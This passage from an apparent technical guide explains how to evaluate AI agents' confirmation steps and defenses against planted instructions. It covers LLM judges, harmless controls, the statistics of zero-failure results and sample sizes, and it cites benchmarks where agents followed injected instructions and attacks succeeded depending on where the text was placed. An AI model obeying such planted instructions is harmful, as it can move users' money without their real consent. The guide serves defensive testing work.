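Code can compare the amounts and account numbers in these records. For descriptions in ordinary language, a developer may want to use a language model as the judge, but should check its verdicts against people's. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for the model that scored results in *INFUSE*, their benchmark for planted instructions. The model missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human reviewers found that the agent had followed a planted instruction. The sample included extra cases that were hard to judge, so the model probably does better on ordinary ones. A majority vote among three models from different companies found about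 95% of the cases that people had identified.

### Factors and harmless controls

A test should vary the things most likely to cause a false approval. For each one, it should also include a control, a similar-looking trial in which the consent is valid and the action should run.

| What varies | Trial the software should stop | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the request | An English speaker who can't read Finnish says "yes" to a request in Finnish | A user who reads Finnish says "yes" to the same request |
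| Number of pending questions | The assistant asks two questions, and the user's "yes" answers only the other one | The assistant asks the same two questions, and the user says "yes, pay him, and yes to the other" |
| Screen or voice | The user receives only half the request and says "yes" | The user receives the whole request in the same way and says "yes" |
| Match between request and tool call | The request says 40 euros and the call says 4,000 | The request and the call both say 4,000, which the user owes |

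A check that blocked every request in Finnish would have a miss rate of zero on the language trials, but the controls would show that it also had a false-block rate of 100% for people who read Finnish. Similarly, the control for a large payment detects a check that blocks 4,000 euros because the amount is high, without comparing it with the request.

The check should receive the same information in the test as in the real product, including any list of languages in the user's settings. Without that list, the check may not be able to distinguish the trial in the first row from its control.

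A defense can get a perfect safety score and still make an agent much less useful. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a filter that stopped every attack on three models doing banking tasks. The filter withheld tools from the agents, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

An agent can also look safe because it never got far enough to do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because their spending limit had cut its runs short. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, pairs each attack with a harmless "capability twin". Its analysis of repeated runs counts the attack results only if the agent succeeded in all four runs of the twin. A confirmation test could apply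 the same rule by leaving out any language in which the agent can't make an ordinary payment.

### What a result of zero can prove

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

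(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Trajectory Labs made 720 unsuccessful attacks on each Claude model in auto mode, running 72 scenarios ten times each. If all the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. If a model that resists a scenario once always resists it, the repeats add no information, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

The truth probably lies between these figures. A standard formula, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research, shows how much repeats reduce the value of a sample:

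*D* = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

*D* is the design effect, the number by which to divide the sample size. *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs and a *ρ* of 0.5, *D* is 5.5. The 720 attempts would then be worth about 131 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 2.3%. *ρ* can't be estimated from these results, because with no failures they are all the same. The cautious choice is therefore to report the 4% limit, or both limits with the assumption behind each.

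*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran coding agents' solutions under tighter restrictions, and none that it could evaluate lost its passing verdict. For a group of solutions from 25 tasks, the upper limit on the rejection rate was 4.95% if the solutions were independent. If only the tasks were independent, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection was 11.29%.

Repeats are still useful, because an agent may behave differently each time. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 cases three times, and the number of successful attacks changed between runs in 14 of its 30 categories. Four clean runs of one scenario are weak evidence. Even if the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 53%.

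After a few repeats, though, the budget is usually better spent on new scenarios. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), running each question ten times instead of once reduces the variance of the average score, a measure of its uncertainty, by 60%. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

The number of trials should depend on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent trials without a failure rule out a rate of 1% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at the same level takes about 3,000. Kaur argues that clean results can be strong evidence against common failures, and that dismissing all safety benchmarks is as much a mistake as trusting them to rule out rare failures.

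### How many trials a comparison needs

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty when there are some failures. Anthropic's miss rate of 17% on 52 overreaching actions probably means nine misses. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 52 (Wilson method) runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be half the published figure or nearly twice it.

The figure of nine is an assumption, because Anthropic gives only percentages. Its first-stage miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs or weighted the cases, and it could settle the question by publishing the counts.

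Comparing two languages takes more trials than most developers might expect. Suppose a confirmation step fails in 5% of trials in English and 10% in Finnish. The number of independent trials needed in each language is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.05 and *p*₂ is 0.10. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 trials per language. With only 100 per language, the developer would detect the difference about 27% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that none exists.

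Using the same scenarios in both languages can reduce the number of scenarios needed. Some scenarios are harder than others in any language, and comparing each with its translation removes that variation. If the results for the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, about 230 scenarios are enough. Miller recommends paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two languages.

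When a developer combines all the languages into one overall failure rate, ten translations of a scenario shouldn't be treated as ten independent scenarios. On a multilingual mathematics test, Miller found that the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, was 1.88 times as large after accounting for the dependence between translations. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does the calculations for paired and grouped results of this kind.

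In a test with real people, each person should ideally face only one trial that the software ought to stop, because several answers from the same person are not independent. Anthropic's study worked this way, and its 1,053 testers would have been enough to compare two languages. The developer can use the same test to compare screen with voice by dividing the people in each language evenly between them. However, if Finnish causes errors only when the assistant speaks it, spoken Finnish needs a large sample of its own.

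### What current benchmarks leave out

Nguyen and colleagues published *INFUSE*, an unusually large benchmark, in October 2026. They tested 19 models on 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios and collected 41,824 attacked runs. They also ran the tasks without attacks, kept full records, and scored safety and usefulness separately. These three practices would suit a test of confirmation steps.

All the tasks, planted instructions and judging prompts in *INFUSE* are in English, so its results can't show whether an agent is equally safe in Finnish. The agents also run each command without asking a user first, so a developer could get an excellent score and still have a confirmation step that accepts any "yes".

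Results from one set-up may not carry over to another, even in English. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test software and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. This is good news for their users, but the researchers didn't look for attacks that work only in those products.

The ranking of models can also change with the location of the planted text. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models with the same planted text in two different places in an agent's input. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order, so the safer model in one place was the less safe one in the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time in the place that benchmarks usually test and 74.6% in the other. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%.

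Most models changed less than these two. For the median model, testing only the usual place understated the higher of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. The study mainly used one type of planted text. Still, a company that chose Gemini 3 Flash for its score in the usual place would have been badly misled. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't assume that the better of two confirmation steps on a screen will also be better by voice.

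### When attackers adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers use it. Each time the check fails, they fix it and rerun the set, until the check stops nearly every attack in it. The low miss rate then describes attacks the developers have already seen, and attackers have no reason to keep using those.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tested trials and future ones are random draws from the same pool, but attackers choose their attempts. An attacker who sees one attempt fail can change it and try again, and needs to succeed only once. Someone with a 5% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and learning from each failure would raise that further.

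This is another reason to be careful with Trajectory Labs' result of zero. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, so the result is good evidence that attacks made for one model don't easily work on the newer ones, but weaker evidence about attacks developed directly against the newer ones. *INFUSE* has a similar gap, because it used attacks written in advance and didn't adapt them to each model.

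One way to test a confirmation step is to keep some scenarios secret from the people who build it, as Apollo Research did with auto mode, and replace them once the developers have seen the results. Another is to hire testers who may change their approach after each attempt, still in the sandbox and with fake money. The developer should report how many attempts the testers made and what they knew about the system, since an hour of failed attempts is little evidence that the step is secure.

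Skilled testers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of tests. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would defeat 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails to defeat a system, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials on a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. The figures are illustrative, and real testers don't know their success rates this precisely.

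However, the campaign has to distinguish a good confirmation step from a bad one. A false message that the plumber has changed banks could succeed against either, because the user knowingly approves the payment. The developer should record such cases separately and leave them out of the miss rate.
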